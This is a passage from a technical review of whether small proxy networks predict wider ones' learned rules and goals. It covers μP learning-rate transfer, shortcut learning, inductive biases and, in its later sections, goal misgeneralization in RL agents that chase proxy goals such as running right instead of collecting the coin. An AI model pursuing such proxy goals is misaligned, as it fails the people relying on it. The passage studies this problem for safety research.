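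The split can also show which examples depend on which directions. Ghosh and colleagues trained one-hidden-layer networks on CIFAR-10 using gradient descent with momentum. For each image, they averaged the direction numbers, weighting each by how much that direction changed the loss on the image. An image with 90% of its loss change from direction 1 and 10% from direction 11 would score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. In a network of width 128, the average score was about 13, so the network learned most images mainly through its leading directions.

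The lowest-scoring images were visually simple pictures of airplanes, and the network learned them early and almost entirely through its first direction. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to simple features but don't identify them. A plain sky in the background is an obvious candidate, and relying on it would be a shortcut. The highest-scoring images were cluttered and came from several classes, and the network never learned them well.

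They then repeated the learning-rate sweep on test images grouped by difficulty. On the easiest 25%, the best rate was nearly the same at all widths and close to the best rate for the full test set. On the hardest 5%, the best rate clearly fell as the networks got wider, and the rate copied from a narrow network did noticeably worse. This shift is hard to see in results for the full test set because so few of its images are hard.

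Ghosh and colleagues warn that copied settings may be a poor choice if the final evaluation is out-of-distribution (its inputs differ from the training data) and consists mostly of hard examples. Their warning is about performance, and they did not compare which cues the networks used. It is still relevant to separating inputs, which also differ from the training data, but these inputs may not behave like the hard images. For example, a CoinRun level with a moved coin may be no harder to play than any other.

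### What this could mean for a shortcut

Ghosh and colleagues did not train on ambiguous data, so any consequences for shortcuts are inferred. Networks of all widths might learn a shortcut through their leading directions, while only wide networks learn the intended rule, through the remainder. Suppose the background gives the right label for 95% of training images, and the object's shape gives it for all of them. Every network could learn the background cue early. The other 5% might resemble the hard images and need directions that improve with width. The best learning rate would depend mostly on the 95%, so it could be the same for a narrow network that relied on the background and a wide one that relied on the shape. A developer who tested only the narrow network would then overestimate how much the wide one relies on the shortcut.

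The error could also go the other way. If the intended rule is simple and the shortcut is subtle, such as a faint watermark, a small network might look safe because it is too narrow to pick up the watermark.

This example is not strictly ambiguous, because 5% of the images contradict the background cue. In the modified CoinRun game, no level contradicts the proxy goal, so a network of any width that has learned that goal through its leading directions has little error left to learn from. In strictly ambiguous cases, the split therefore gives more reason to expect a simple shortcut to persist at every width than to expect wide networks to drop it.

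The measurements don't establish even that expectation. Ghosh and colleagues choose the leading directions again at each step and compare widths by how much those directions reduce the loss. Two networks could reduce the loss by the same amount while using different cues, as the narrow and wide versions of the two-cue model do. Some indirect evidence suggests that what networks learn also matches across widths. The lists of easiest images overlapped across widths and random seeds, more than the lists of hardest images did, and Vyas and colleagues found similar internal representations in wide networks. But neither result involves inputs on which two rules disagree.

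Ghosh and colleagues' framework would allow a more direct test, because it works for any number measured after training. A team could measure shortcut use instead of the average loss and sweep the learning rate at several widths.

### Stable curvature in networks that drift apart

A related explanation of transfer concerns the curvature of the loss. In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) tracked the sharpness, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. On a quadratic loss with sharpness λ, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges if λ exceeds 2/η. In neural networks, the sharpness often rises during training until it nears this threshold, then stays close to it.

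In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 under μP, sharpness followed almost the same path at every width, and the best learning rate transferred. Under the NTK parameterization, wider networks had lower sharpness and the best rate did not transfer. Noci and colleagues found the same association in other image models and in GPT-2, and it also held for depth. Under a version of μP that covers depth, networks with one layer in each residual block had consistent sharpness and a stable best rate, while networks with two layers per block had neither.

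Other quantities differed more across widths as training went on, even under μP. Noci and colleagues used a network of width 4,096 to approximate the infinite-width limit and found that the gap in loss grew faster than t^0.6, where t is training time. The gap in the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel grew roughly like t², so doubling the training time made it about four times larger.

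The kernel governs how much a training step on one input changes the prediction on another, so it is more relevant than sharpness to how networks separate inputs. But its largest eigenvalue is a crude summary, and it could differ because wide networks learn the same things faster, so this drift does not prove that they learn different rules. Noci and colleagues' results do show that networks can match closely in sharpness, the property linked to the learning rate, while differing increasingly in others.

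Matching sharpness is also weak evidence of a shared solution because, when sharpness settles near 2/η, it depends on the learning rate the developer chose. Two networks trained at the same rate on unrelated data could end up with the same sharpness. The comparison with NTK networks is more informative, because at large widths sharpness rises to the threshold only if the features change. A consistent rise therefore suggests that networks of every width are learning features, but it doesn't show which ones.

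Sharpness may not even determine the best learning rate. Ghosh and colleagues consider the connection between the two unclear, and Sakai and Imaizumi's linear network shows why. In that model the training data have several independent directions, each with a strength that controls how quickly the network learns it. The strongest direction sets the sharpness. For long training runs, and in suitable units, the best constant rate approaches

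2 ÷ (strength of strongest direction + strength of weakest direction).

The table applies this formula to three made-up networks. The last column shows how much of the initial error remains in the weakest direction after 10 steps at the given learning rate.

| Strongest | Weakest | Best rate | Error left in weakest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.6% |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 11% |
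| 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.18 | 29% |

The networks with weakest strengths of 0.4 and 0.2 share a best rate, but one has almost finished learning its weakest direction and the other hasn't. Sakai and Imaizumi prove more generally that the random differences that come with finite width can change the final loss while leaving the best rate the same, to a first approximation. If only the weakest direction distinguished the intended rule from a shortcut, the best rate would not show how much of the intended rule a network had learned. The two networks with a strongest strength of 1.6 have the same sharpness but different best rates.

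They also prove that transfer remains fast in their model when training gets longer as width n grows, provided that the number of steps grows more slowly than √n. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. At width 4,096, √n is only 64, and real training runs take far more steps than that.

Hong and Wang (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *On the Provable Separation of Scales in Maximal Update Parameterization*. They prove that in very wide networks under μP, large-scale properties such as the shape of the loss landscape settle much sooner than individual weights. This explains why developers can often choose good hyperparameters early in a run.

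Slow-moving weights are not evidence of different solutions, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes many weights and leaves the function exactly the same. The loss landscape also settles early, which is a bigger problem for inferring goals from a stable learning rate. If the first part of training is enough to pick the rate, the rate can't carry much information about what the network learns later, such as how to recognize a coin.

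### What weight decay keeps constant

All these explanations assume that μP does roughly what its theory describes. Kosson and colleagues dispute this for language models. They measure how much a training step changes a layer's output relative to the output's current size, and they split that change into two factors:

relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative change in weights.

The alignment ratio compares how well a layer's weight update lines up with the layer's inputs to how well its existing weights do. μP's derivation assumes that this ratio grows like √n, where n is the network's width. If so, the relative change to the weights should shrink like 1/√n to keep outputs changing at the same rate at every width.

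In Llama-style models the ratio depended on width at the very start, but it soon fell to about 1 at every width. The main reason is the batch size. An update combines the contributions of all the tokens in a batch, and for any one token the other contributions act as interference. If the contributions are uncorrelated, the interference is larger than the token's own effect by a factor of about √(B/n), where B is the number of tokens in the batch and n is the width. Kosson and colleagues used about a million tokens per batch, which makes the interference roughly 23 times as large as the token's own effect at width 2,048. The infinite-width theory instead assumes that the width is far greater than the number of tokens in the batch.

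Once the alignment ratio is about 1 everywhere, networks of all widths need the same relative change in weights, which weight decay can provide. In AdamW, the version of Adam that most language models are trained with, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The growth from updates and the shrinkage from decay eventually balance, and each step then changes the weights by a relative amount proportional to √(ηλ).

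When a model becomes 16 times wider, μP divides the learning rate η for hidden layers by 16. If the weight decay λ stays the same, the relative change in weights late in training falls to a quarter, which matches μP's theory but is too small in practice. If λ grows 16 times instead, the product ηλ and the relative change stay the same. Developers call this independent weight decay, and it gave much better transfer in Kosson and colleagues' experiments. In this setup, weight decay gradually cancels μP's rule.

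μP's learning-rate rule still makes the start of training gentler, because it keeps updates in wide networks small until weight decay takes over. Kosson and colleagues largely reproduced this benefit without the rule by raising the learning rate exponentially at the start of training. Lengthening the usual linear increase did not work as well.

These findings weaken the shared-limit view for language models, because Yang and Hu's limit assumes conditions that hold only briefly in such runs. Their theorem also does not cover the combination that Kosson and colleagues used, which Everett and colleagues recommended.

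The networks might still learn nearly the same function for some other reason. Independent weight decay keeps their features changing at the same relative pace, which is the kind of stability μP was meant to provide. But that pace does not determine which features they learn. A narrow and a wide network could both change their features by 1% per step while one learns to detect walls and the other coins.

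Kosson and colleagues' runs without weight decay show another way a learning rate can look stable. The weights keep growing and end up roughly proportional in size to the run's highest learning rate. The updates are also proportional to that rate, so the relative change in the weights no longer depends much on it. Learning rates transferred to some extent in these runs, and Kosson and colleagues believe this is a key reason.

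Kosson and colleagues found one sign that the learning rate affects which solution a network learns. In image classifiers trained on ImageNet, smaller feature changes gave the lowest training loss as width grew, while larger ones gave the lowest loss on held-out images, so the best rate depends on whether the developer measures loss on training or held-out images. If high rates favour solutions that generalize better to new images similar to the training images, they might also affect whether a network learns a shortcut or the intended rule, but the researchers did not test that.

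### Where the best rate jumps

The best learning rate sometimes changes when what networks learn changes. As a network gets larger and the dataset stays the same, its test error may fall, rise again around the size at which it can just fit all the training examples, and then fall a second time, a pattern called double descent. In *Learning Rates Do Not Transfer Across Double Descent*, Kalra and Barkeshli found that the best rate for test performance is fairly consistent among networks too small to fit all the data, and also among those large enough to do so, but changes sharply between the two groups. A rate tuned on a small network can therefore be wrong for a large one even when the best rate looks steady across small networks.

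Networks on either side of the transition have clearly learned different functions, since only the larger ones fit all the training examples. Here a failed transfer is a useful sign that the solution has changed. The steady learning rate among the larger networks tells us less about whether they share a solution, because they can fit the data in many ways, and two different rules can both fit the training examples perfectly.

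The jump is consistent with the shared-limit view, because sufficiently wide networks all lie on the same side of the transition. But proxy models must be wide enough to be on that side too. Language models that see each text only once are less likely to run into this problem than models fine-tuned for many passes over a small dataset.

Kalra and Barkeshli also report that weight decay and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the examples) each make transfer more reliable, through different mechanisms. Developers routinely use both. As with Blake and colleagues' changes to μP, more reliable transfer doesn't necessarily mean that narrow and wide networks agree more on separating inputs.

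## Whether preferences between rules stay the same as models grow

Researchers can measure a network's preference between two rules by training it on data that fits both and testing it on inputs where the rules give different answers. If this preference stayed the same across widths, researchers could use small networks to predict which rule large ones would learn from such data, whether or not their learning rates matched. Theory gives some reason to expect a stable preference when one rule is much easier to learn than the other. The experiments are harder to interpret because most changed depth, data or architecture instead of width.

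### A linear shortcut against XOR

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses training on data where an easy rule and a harder one both predict the label. Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The harder rule is XOR (exclusive or), which gives the correct label, +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match. The easy rule uses only the third value, a shortcut that equals the label on all but a fraction λ of the training examples. The remaining values are noise.

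The network has one hidden layer of p units and computes

f(x) = (1/p) × Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x).

Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers on fresh batches of examples, using the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes). LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d grows, the trained network gets almost every input right when the shortcut agrees with XOR and almost every input wrong when it does not. Without the shortcut, the same amount of training would be enough to learn XOR.

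The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log(d), so exceptions to the shortcut must become very rare. It therefore covers data that are arbitrarily close to strictly ambiguous.

It also loosely restricts the width. The number of hidden units must be well above log⁵(d) and below some fixed power of d, and the shortcut wins throughout that range. The lower limit may be stricter than necessary. At d = 100, log⁵(d) is about 2,000, but in simulations the shortcut already won in networks with 10 units.

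LaBonte and Muthukumar state the theorem for mean-field scaling rather than μP, but the two are equivalent for a network with one hidden layer, so the theorem is good evidence that a preference can hold across widths under μP. The theorem allows a wide range of learning rates, and within that range the rate affects how long training takes but not which rule the network learns.

The shortcut wins because it gets a larger initial push. At first the network's output is close to zero, so every example pushes on the weights about equally. The shortcut predicts the label by itself, so most examples push a unit's weight on it in the same direction. Neither of the two XOR values predicts anything alone, so their pushes mostly cancel unless the unit already responds to the right combination. Both parts then grow exponentially, but the initial push on the XOR part is smaller by a factor of about √d,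 or 100 when d is 10,000. Such a shortcut would probably belong to what Ghosh and colleagues call the leading directions.

The shortcut then slows the learning of XOR. Once the network classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, those examples contribute little to the gradient of the logistic loss. At a margin of 3 on the logit scale, an example's contribution is about 5% of its maximum. Only the exceptions still contribute strongly, and there are very few of them.

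### How long the shortcut lasts

When exceptions are more common, the network can eventually learn XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate how long this takes with a simplified model of a single hidden unit. If the XOR part starts with strength w₀, it overtakes the shortcut after about

(1/η) × log(√γ / w₀) ÷ (2λ(1 − λ)γ)

steps, where η is the learning rate and γ = log((1 − λ)/λ). The table applies this formula with w₀ = 0.01 and η = 0.05.

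| Exceptions to the shortcut | Steps until XOR overtakes it |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 200 |
| 2% | about 700 |
| 0.2% | about 4,500 |

As the share of exceptions approaches zero, the number of steps needed to favor XOR over the shortcut grows without limit. Suppose 2% of examples are exceptions, the proxy trains for 500 steps, and the target trains for 2,000. In this simplified model, the proxy would follow the shortcut and the target would mostly follow XOR, even if the two networks had the same width.

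In simulations with more exceptions, some hidden units came to respond to XOR while others kept responding to the shortcut, and the network never fully unlearned it. There is no full theory of this case yet, although LaBonte and Muthukumar expect one to be possible for infinitely wide networks. Width could matter more in this case, because in a network with ten units, chance might have a large effect on how many switch to XOR.

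### A penalty on large weights

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) give a case where shortcut use does change with width. In their regression setup, the label depends only on core features, such as the boat in a photograph, but these are correlated with spurious features, such as the blue background. To measure reliance on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object and check whether the model's output still tracks the original label.

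Their results depend on ridge regularization, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Take a model with two inputs, a digit and a colour, each coded as +1 or −1. The label is the digit, and the colour matches it on 95% of images, so their correlation is 0.9. With plenty of data and a penalty of strength τ, the trained model gives the colour a weight of

0.9τ ÷ ((1 + τ)² − 0.81).

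Without a penalty, this weight is zero because the digit explains the labels perfectly. It rises to 0.04 at τ = 0.01 and 0.225 at τ = 0.1. The penalty favours spreading weight over correlated inputs, since two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under some conditions on the data, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious features. A developer who tunes the penalty for average loss therefore also changes how much the model relies on those features, probably without knowing it.

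To study width, they use a network with p hidden units whose first layer stays random, so that training changes only the output weights. For very large p, its predictions match those of a linear model with a different penalty:

effective penalty = A + B × λ/p.

Here λ is the penalty the developer sets (no longer the share of exceptions), and A and B do not depend on width. In one of their settings, with 800 inputs, 2,000 training examples and a nearly linear activation function, A is 0.004 and B is 800. If λ = 1, the effective penalty is 0.044 at a width of 20,000 and 0.008 at a width of 200,000. These figures are illustrative, because the proof needs larger widths. Where reliance on the shortcut rises with the effective penalty, the wider network would use the shortcut less.

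According to the formula, the developer can also prevent this change by increasing λ in proportion to p, which keeps the effective penalty the same at every width. The networks should then agree in their predictions on separating inputs too, because the match with the linear model holds for individual predictions, including on inputs from a different distribution. Shortcut use would need its own scaling rule, like the prior precision that Bergna and colleagues studied.

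Bombari and Mondelli's proof is about a network with a frozen first layer, which learns no features, so it is closer to the kernel limits than to μP. But μP does not keep the best weight decay constant as models grow either, and weight decay also penalizes large weights. A similar drift in shortcut use could therefore occur in networks that do learn features, though the proof does not cover them.

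### Surface rules and linguistic rules

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested whether language models favor rules about a sentence's surface or rules about its grammar. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, which is pretrained by filling in missing words, to sort sentences into two classes.

In one of their tasks, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". No sentence in the second class had either property. The model could therefore learn a linguistic rule about the verb or a surface rule about the word "the". Pairing four linguistic features with five surface features gave 20 such tasks.

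Each test sentence had only one of the two properties. Warstadt and colleagues summarize the model's answers with a linguistic bias score, which is the correlation between those answers and the linguistic rule's answers. A score of 1 means that the model always follows the linguistic rule, −1 means that it always follows the surface rule, and 0 means that it has no consistent preference. If a model follows the linguistic rule on 80% of the sentences in each class, its score is 0.6.

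A model might follow the surface rule because it can't recognize the linguistic feature. To check this, Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on unambiguous versions of the tasks and set aside results for features that it failed to learn. Most models, including those with little pretraining, could recognize the linguistic features but usually preferred the surface ones.

More pretraining changed this preference. Warstadt and colleagues measured its strength by replacing a small share of the fine-tuning examples with sentences that contradicted the surface rule. The table shows roughly how many of these sentences it took for the models to begin favoring the linguistic rule.

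| Words of pretraining text | Contradicting examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | often none |

Even the model trained on 30 billion words followed the surface rule much of the time, depending on the pair of features. It usually preferred grammar to the presence of "the", but like the other models it strongly preferred capitalization to grammar.

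The models trained on 10 million words or more all had the same architecture, with 125 million parameters, so width cannot explain the change among them. (The models trained on 1 million words were smaller.) The amount of text is the most likely cause, although a different team trained the 30-billion-word model on a wider mix of sources. There were three pretrained models for each smaller amount of text, differing in batch size or training length, and Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned every model at three learning rates.

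Proxy models usually train on much less text than their targets, as in the GPT-3 test of μTransfer. If a preference can change between 1 billion and 30 billion words of training in a network of fixed size, a proxy could mispredict the target's preference even if width had no effect.

### Grammar rules at different depths

Turning statements into questions is another way to test whether a learner follows surface rules or grammar. "The dog will run" becomes "Will the dog run?" A learner could move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence (a linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (a hierarchical rule). The two rules give the same result on simple sentences but differ on "The dog that can bark will run", where the linear rule produces "Can the dog that bark will run?"

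In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers from scratch on sentences that fit both rules. They kept the data and width fixed, varied the depth from 2 to 10 layers, and trained 10 networks at each depth. Most networks of intermediate depth eventually learned the hierarchical rule, but the shallowest and deepest rarely or never did. The pattern was the same on a second task, changing verbs from past to present tense.

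Hierarchical behaviour became more common with depth up to a peak, then less common. A developer who fitted a trend only to networks shallower than the peak would have wrongly expected the deepest ones to show even more of it.

Murty and colleagues also tried three learning rates. As in the two-cue model, the best rate stayed the same in all their experiments while the preference between rules changed. This evidence is coarse because the three rates covered only a factor of ten and the best was the highest, so a finer or wider sweep might have found that the best rate shifted. The networks also differed in depth, which the basic version of μP does not cover.

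Training length also mattered. Networks handled familiar sentences almost perfectly long before they learned the hierarchical rule. Earlier studies had stopped training at that point and concluded that transformers fail at this kind of generalization. On questions, average accuracy on the separating sentences was below 40% at that point and rose to about 80% with longer training.

### The closest test of width

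Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, compared models of different widths pretrained on the same text. They used T5-style models, which turn one text into another, with 8 encoder layers, 8 decoder layers and widths from 256 to 1,024. They pretrained one set on 5 million words of speech to children and the other on 10 million words of Wikipedia, then fine-tuned both on ambiguous questions. The table gives the share of separating sentences on which each model moved the correct auxiliary.

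| Width | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 62% | 7% |
| 384 | 68% | 35% |
| 512 | 73% | 46% |
| 768 | 61% | 45% |
| 1,024 | 57% | 26% |

Models of every width moved the correct auxiliary more often than not after training on speech to children, and none did after training on Wikipedia. A small model would therefore have predicted the majority behaviour of a large one in both cases, but its accuracy would have been a poor guide to the large model's accuracy. After training on Wikipedia, accuracy rose from 7% to 46% as width doubled, then fell to 26% when it doubled again.

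These changes may not all come from width. Mueller and Linzen pretrained each model only once, so they could not measure how much pretraining runs of the same width differ. The standard deviations across their five fine-tuning runs per model reached 10 percentage points, and those runs capture only part of the randomness. The models also almost certainly trained on these small collections many times, and Vyas and colleagues found that networks of different widths behave less alike when they train on repeated data.

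The learning rate is another possible cause. The paper's main text does not mention μP. If every model trained at the same rate, the widest might have done worse because that rate was too high for them. An experiment under μP would largely remove this uncertainty.

In the same paper, Mueller and Linzen also compared published T5 models, all pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text. They looked at versions of a 12-layer model that differed from it in only one dimension. Adding parameters through more layers raised accuracy about five times as fast as adding them through a larger hidden size. The training data were again the same, so a network's shape can affect its preference by itself. A proxy that is narrower than the target but equally deep, as in the GPT-3 test, avoids the larger of these two effects.

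### One design, fifty random seeds

Training data can determine which rule a model learns even when no example distinguishes the two rules. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis trained transformers of the same design on the same ambiguous questions and on a second task, copying statements word for word. Only the statements varied. Some had a clause in the middle, as in "The dog that can bark will run", and others had all their extra clauses at the end.

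The copied statements affected which rule the networks learned, even though copying a statement shows nothing about how to form a question. All 50 networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule when none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, but the networks strongly favoured that rule when every copied statement had one. Qin and colleagues suggest that such sentences force a network to track which verb goes with which subject, and that a tree structure is an efficient way to do this.

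With mixtures of the two kinds of statement, the results depended heavily on the random seed. Every network answered familiar questions perfectly. On separating questions, some networks settled at 100% accuracy, others settled at 0%, and the rest kept switching between rules during training. An average of 50% could therefore mean that half the networks had learned one rule and half the other, with no single network scoring near 50%.

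All-or-nothing outcomes make model sizes hard to compare. Suppose 7 out of 10 networks learn the hierarchical rule at one size and 4 out of 10 at another. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. With 10 networks per depth, Murty and colleagues could detect a change from almost none to most, but not a moderate one. Estimating the rate at one width to within 10 percentage points could require about 100 networks.

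### Networks that pass over the simpler cue

Experiments on images show that whether a network chooses the simpler rule depends on its architecture, although LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem might suggest that networks always do. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning* (2021), Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into two classes and added a fourth channel to each image, alongside red, green and blue. The new channel contained a pattern that also revealed the class and that a linear rule could detect. A network could use either the photograph or the pattern to identify the class.

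A fully connected network always used the pattern. Two convolutional networks, LeNet and ResNet-18, used it only when it pointed in a direction their architecture is especially sensitive to. Otherwise they ignored the pattern and classified the photographs, even though this rule was more complicated and less accurate on test images. These results are averages over three random seeds.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found the sensitive directions before training, by measuring how strongly the outputs of randomly initialized networks respond to small changes in the input. In principle, a team could repeat this measurement at several widths. If the directions stayed the same, that would be some evidence that widening a convolutional network does not change this part of its inductive bias. Their experiment compared architectures, not widths, so it does not settle this.

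### Two versions of GPT-3

Large language models can also learn a task from a few examples in their prompt, without changing their weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models 16 labelled examples that fit two rules. For example, all the inputs labelled 1 might be positive film reviews, and all those labelled 0 negative restaurant reviews. They then tested the models on inputs that the two rules label differently, such as positive restaurant reviews.

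The table shows how often each model followed the usual rule for the task, such as sentiment, instead of an alternative such as length, topic or punctuation. The figures are averages over several alternatives.

| Task | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the review positive? | 89% | 97% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 46% | 46% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 32% | 66% |
| Is the answer to the question yes? | 38% | 73% |

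On the last two tasks, the models had opposite preferences. Si and colleagues say the models differ mainly in their pretraining data and in the additional instruction tuning of text-davinci-002, which trained it to follow written requests. The results are further evidence that data and later training can reverse a preference, but they don't show whether size can, because this was not a comparison of sizes.

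Si and colleagues left out smaller GPT-3 models because these often did no better than chance on the harder tasks. A model that guesses will follow each rule about half the time, which looks the same as having no preference. So we can't use small models to forecast preferences on tasks that only large models can do. Si and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Jerry Wei, Jane Pan and others, which found that only larger models can learn from examples whose labels contradict what the words normally mean. This suggests some preferences change with scale, though larger language models usually differ from smaller ones in other ways besides size.

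### Separating the effect of width from the effect of data

These experiments were not designed to answer whether preferences transfer across widths, and each changed something different.

| Experiment | What varied | Repetitions | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warstadt and colleagues | mainly amount of pretraining text | 3 models per amount, 1 for the largest | three fine-tuning rates, all reported |
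| Murty and colleagues | depth | 10 networks per depth | best of three |
| Mueller and Linzen | width, depth and text | 1 pretraining run, 5 fine-tuning runs | fine-tuning settings from earlier work |
| Qin and colleagues | training data | 50 networks per dataset | from earlier work |
| Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues | architecture and direction of the simple cue | 3 networks per setting | same schedule for every architecture |
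| Si and colleagues | pretraining data and instruction tuning | 3 sets of prompts | none, since the weights did not change |

Mueller and Linzen's figures show why it matters to vary one thing at a time. Their width-256 model trained on Wikipedia moved the correct auxiliary 7% of the time, and their width-512 model trained on speech to children did so 73% of the time. Width accounts for 39 points of the increase and the text for 27 if we widen the model first, but width accounts for only 11 points and the text for 55 if we change the text first.

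The effect of width therefore depends on the data, so the total change in a preference does not divide neatly into a part due to width and a part due to data. Measuring how a preference changes with width on one body of text may not show how it would change on another. Larger models usually train on more text, and often on a different mix, so comparing a small released model with a large one cannot separate the two effects either.

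The data had the larger and more consistent effect in these experiments. At every width, speech to children gave better results than twice as many words of Wikipedia. In another test, at width 512, Mueller and Linzen found that models needed about a billion words of Wikipedia to get most of the separating questions right, but only 5 million words of speech to children. Mixing the speech to children into 100 million words of Wikipedia did not help. Developers therefore can't assume that a small amount of helpful text will have the same effect when mixed into a much larger collection.

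None of the language or image experiments varied width under μP while holding the training data fixed. The XOR theorem comes closest because it covers many widths under an equivalent scaling, but it concerns a case where one rule is far easier to learn. The two rules in the grammar experiments seem more evenly matched, since a different random seed or a small change in the data could change which one the network learned. Greater width could plausibly change the outcome in such cases too, and the theorem gives no reason to expect otherwise.

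The missing experiment would not take much compute. A team could train about 100 networks at each of several widths on the same ambiguous sentences, in the same order, and measure how many learn each rule. It could then repeat the test with more text at a single width. Using μP would make the team less likely to mistake the effect of a badly scaled learning rate for an effect of width.

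## Whether learned goals stay the same as models grow

A preference between two cues becomes a goal when a network can act on it. In the grammar experiments, a model only had to choose which word to move. An agent that aims for the right-hand end of a level also has to jump gaps and avoid enemies on levels it has never seen, even when its path no longer leads to the coin. Predicting a large agent's goal from a small agent's is therefore harder than predicting a preference, because the two agents may also differ in skill.

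### Competence and aim

Shah and colleagues use tuning to distinguish a model's capabilities from its goals. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief fine-tuning, makes it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour, and they often form a spectrum.

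One of their agents shows such a spectrum. It earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so "prefer shields while there are monsters" and "always prefer shields" worked about equally well. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so its goal lay somewhere between these two preferences. Agents of different sizes could fall at different points on such a spectrum, so whether they have the same goal would be a matter of degree.

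Differences in skill can also look like differences in goal. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses small mazes where an agent can go to an object with the right colour or one with the right shape. Even an agent that moved at random usually reached one of the objects before time ran out, so the study plots preferences together with capabilities. Suppose a small and a large agent both choose colour 90% of the time when they navigate properly, but the small one wanders randomly in half its episodes and reaches each object equally often in those. The small agent will end at the colour match in 70% of episodes and the large one in 90%, although their preferences are identical.

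### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran four main experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning. In each, they changed something at test time that had been constant, or nearly so, during training.

| Environment | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin at the right-hand end | coin anywhere reachable | ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin |
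| Maze with cheese | cheese in the top right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | yellow line as the target | red line and yellow gem | chose the gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the last environment, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Collecting every key helps when keys are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful. The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds a second reward that gives points for keys as well as chests, so researchers can score the same behaviour under both rewards. Levels with 10 keys and 3 chests mostly separate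 the two goals, while levels with 3 keys and 10 chests mostly do not.

Contrary data removed some proxy goals more easily than others. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In the cheese maze, the cheese could appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. The CoinRun agent was also partly guided by the coin. Even when every training level had the coin at the end, it missed a moved coin less often than an agent that could not see coins.

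The behaviour was consistent across several random seeds, but all these agents had the same basic architecture, and the team did not vary its size. The table counts episodes, so it does not show how often a newly trained agent would learn each goal. Each run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so a proper comparison, such as one with 100 agents at each of four widths, would take about 12,000 processor-hours even if the wider agents took no longer to train. A first comparison might need less computing time if it used the simplified mazes in *Colour versus Shape*, which reproduced the line-and-gem result.

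### Goals in behaviour and goals inside a network

Two agents that compute the same function act alike in the same situations, so any goal that describes one agent's behaviour also describes the other's. Where models share an infinite-width limit, they would therefore share a goal in this behavioural sense.

A represented goal requires a quantity inside the network that stands for the objective and that the network uses to choose its actions. Two agents that always run right could behave identically even if one plans a route to the end of the level and the other has learned a large set of habits, such as jumping whenever it meets a gap. To tell them apart, researchers would have to look inside the networks, for example by altering the quantity thought to represent the goal and checking whether the actions change to match.

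Langosco and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in CoinRun. Their agents have two parts on top of a shared network. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow, which guides the actor's training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on it. The critic seemed to assign high value to the wall where the coin had always been.

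The team then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. An actor pursuing what the critic valued would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. This supports "go right" over "go to the wall" as the description of the agent's behaviour. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour. Similarly, matching representations in a small and a large agent would be weak evidence of a shared goal unless those representations were known to drive the agents' actions.

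Langosco and colleagues also checked their formal definition, which compares goal-seeking with a fixed routine as explanations of an agent's path. They applied it to scripted paths on a 20-by-20 grid. For a path that led reliably to the goal's old location, the goal-seeking explanation had a probability of 0.9999. For a path that started in an unfamiliar place and wandered at random, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and researchers would need a sensible list of candidate goals. Goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, in which a trained network runs its own search for actions that serve an internal objective, and Langosco and colleagues say their work does not address mesa-optimization.

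### Experiments that vary scale

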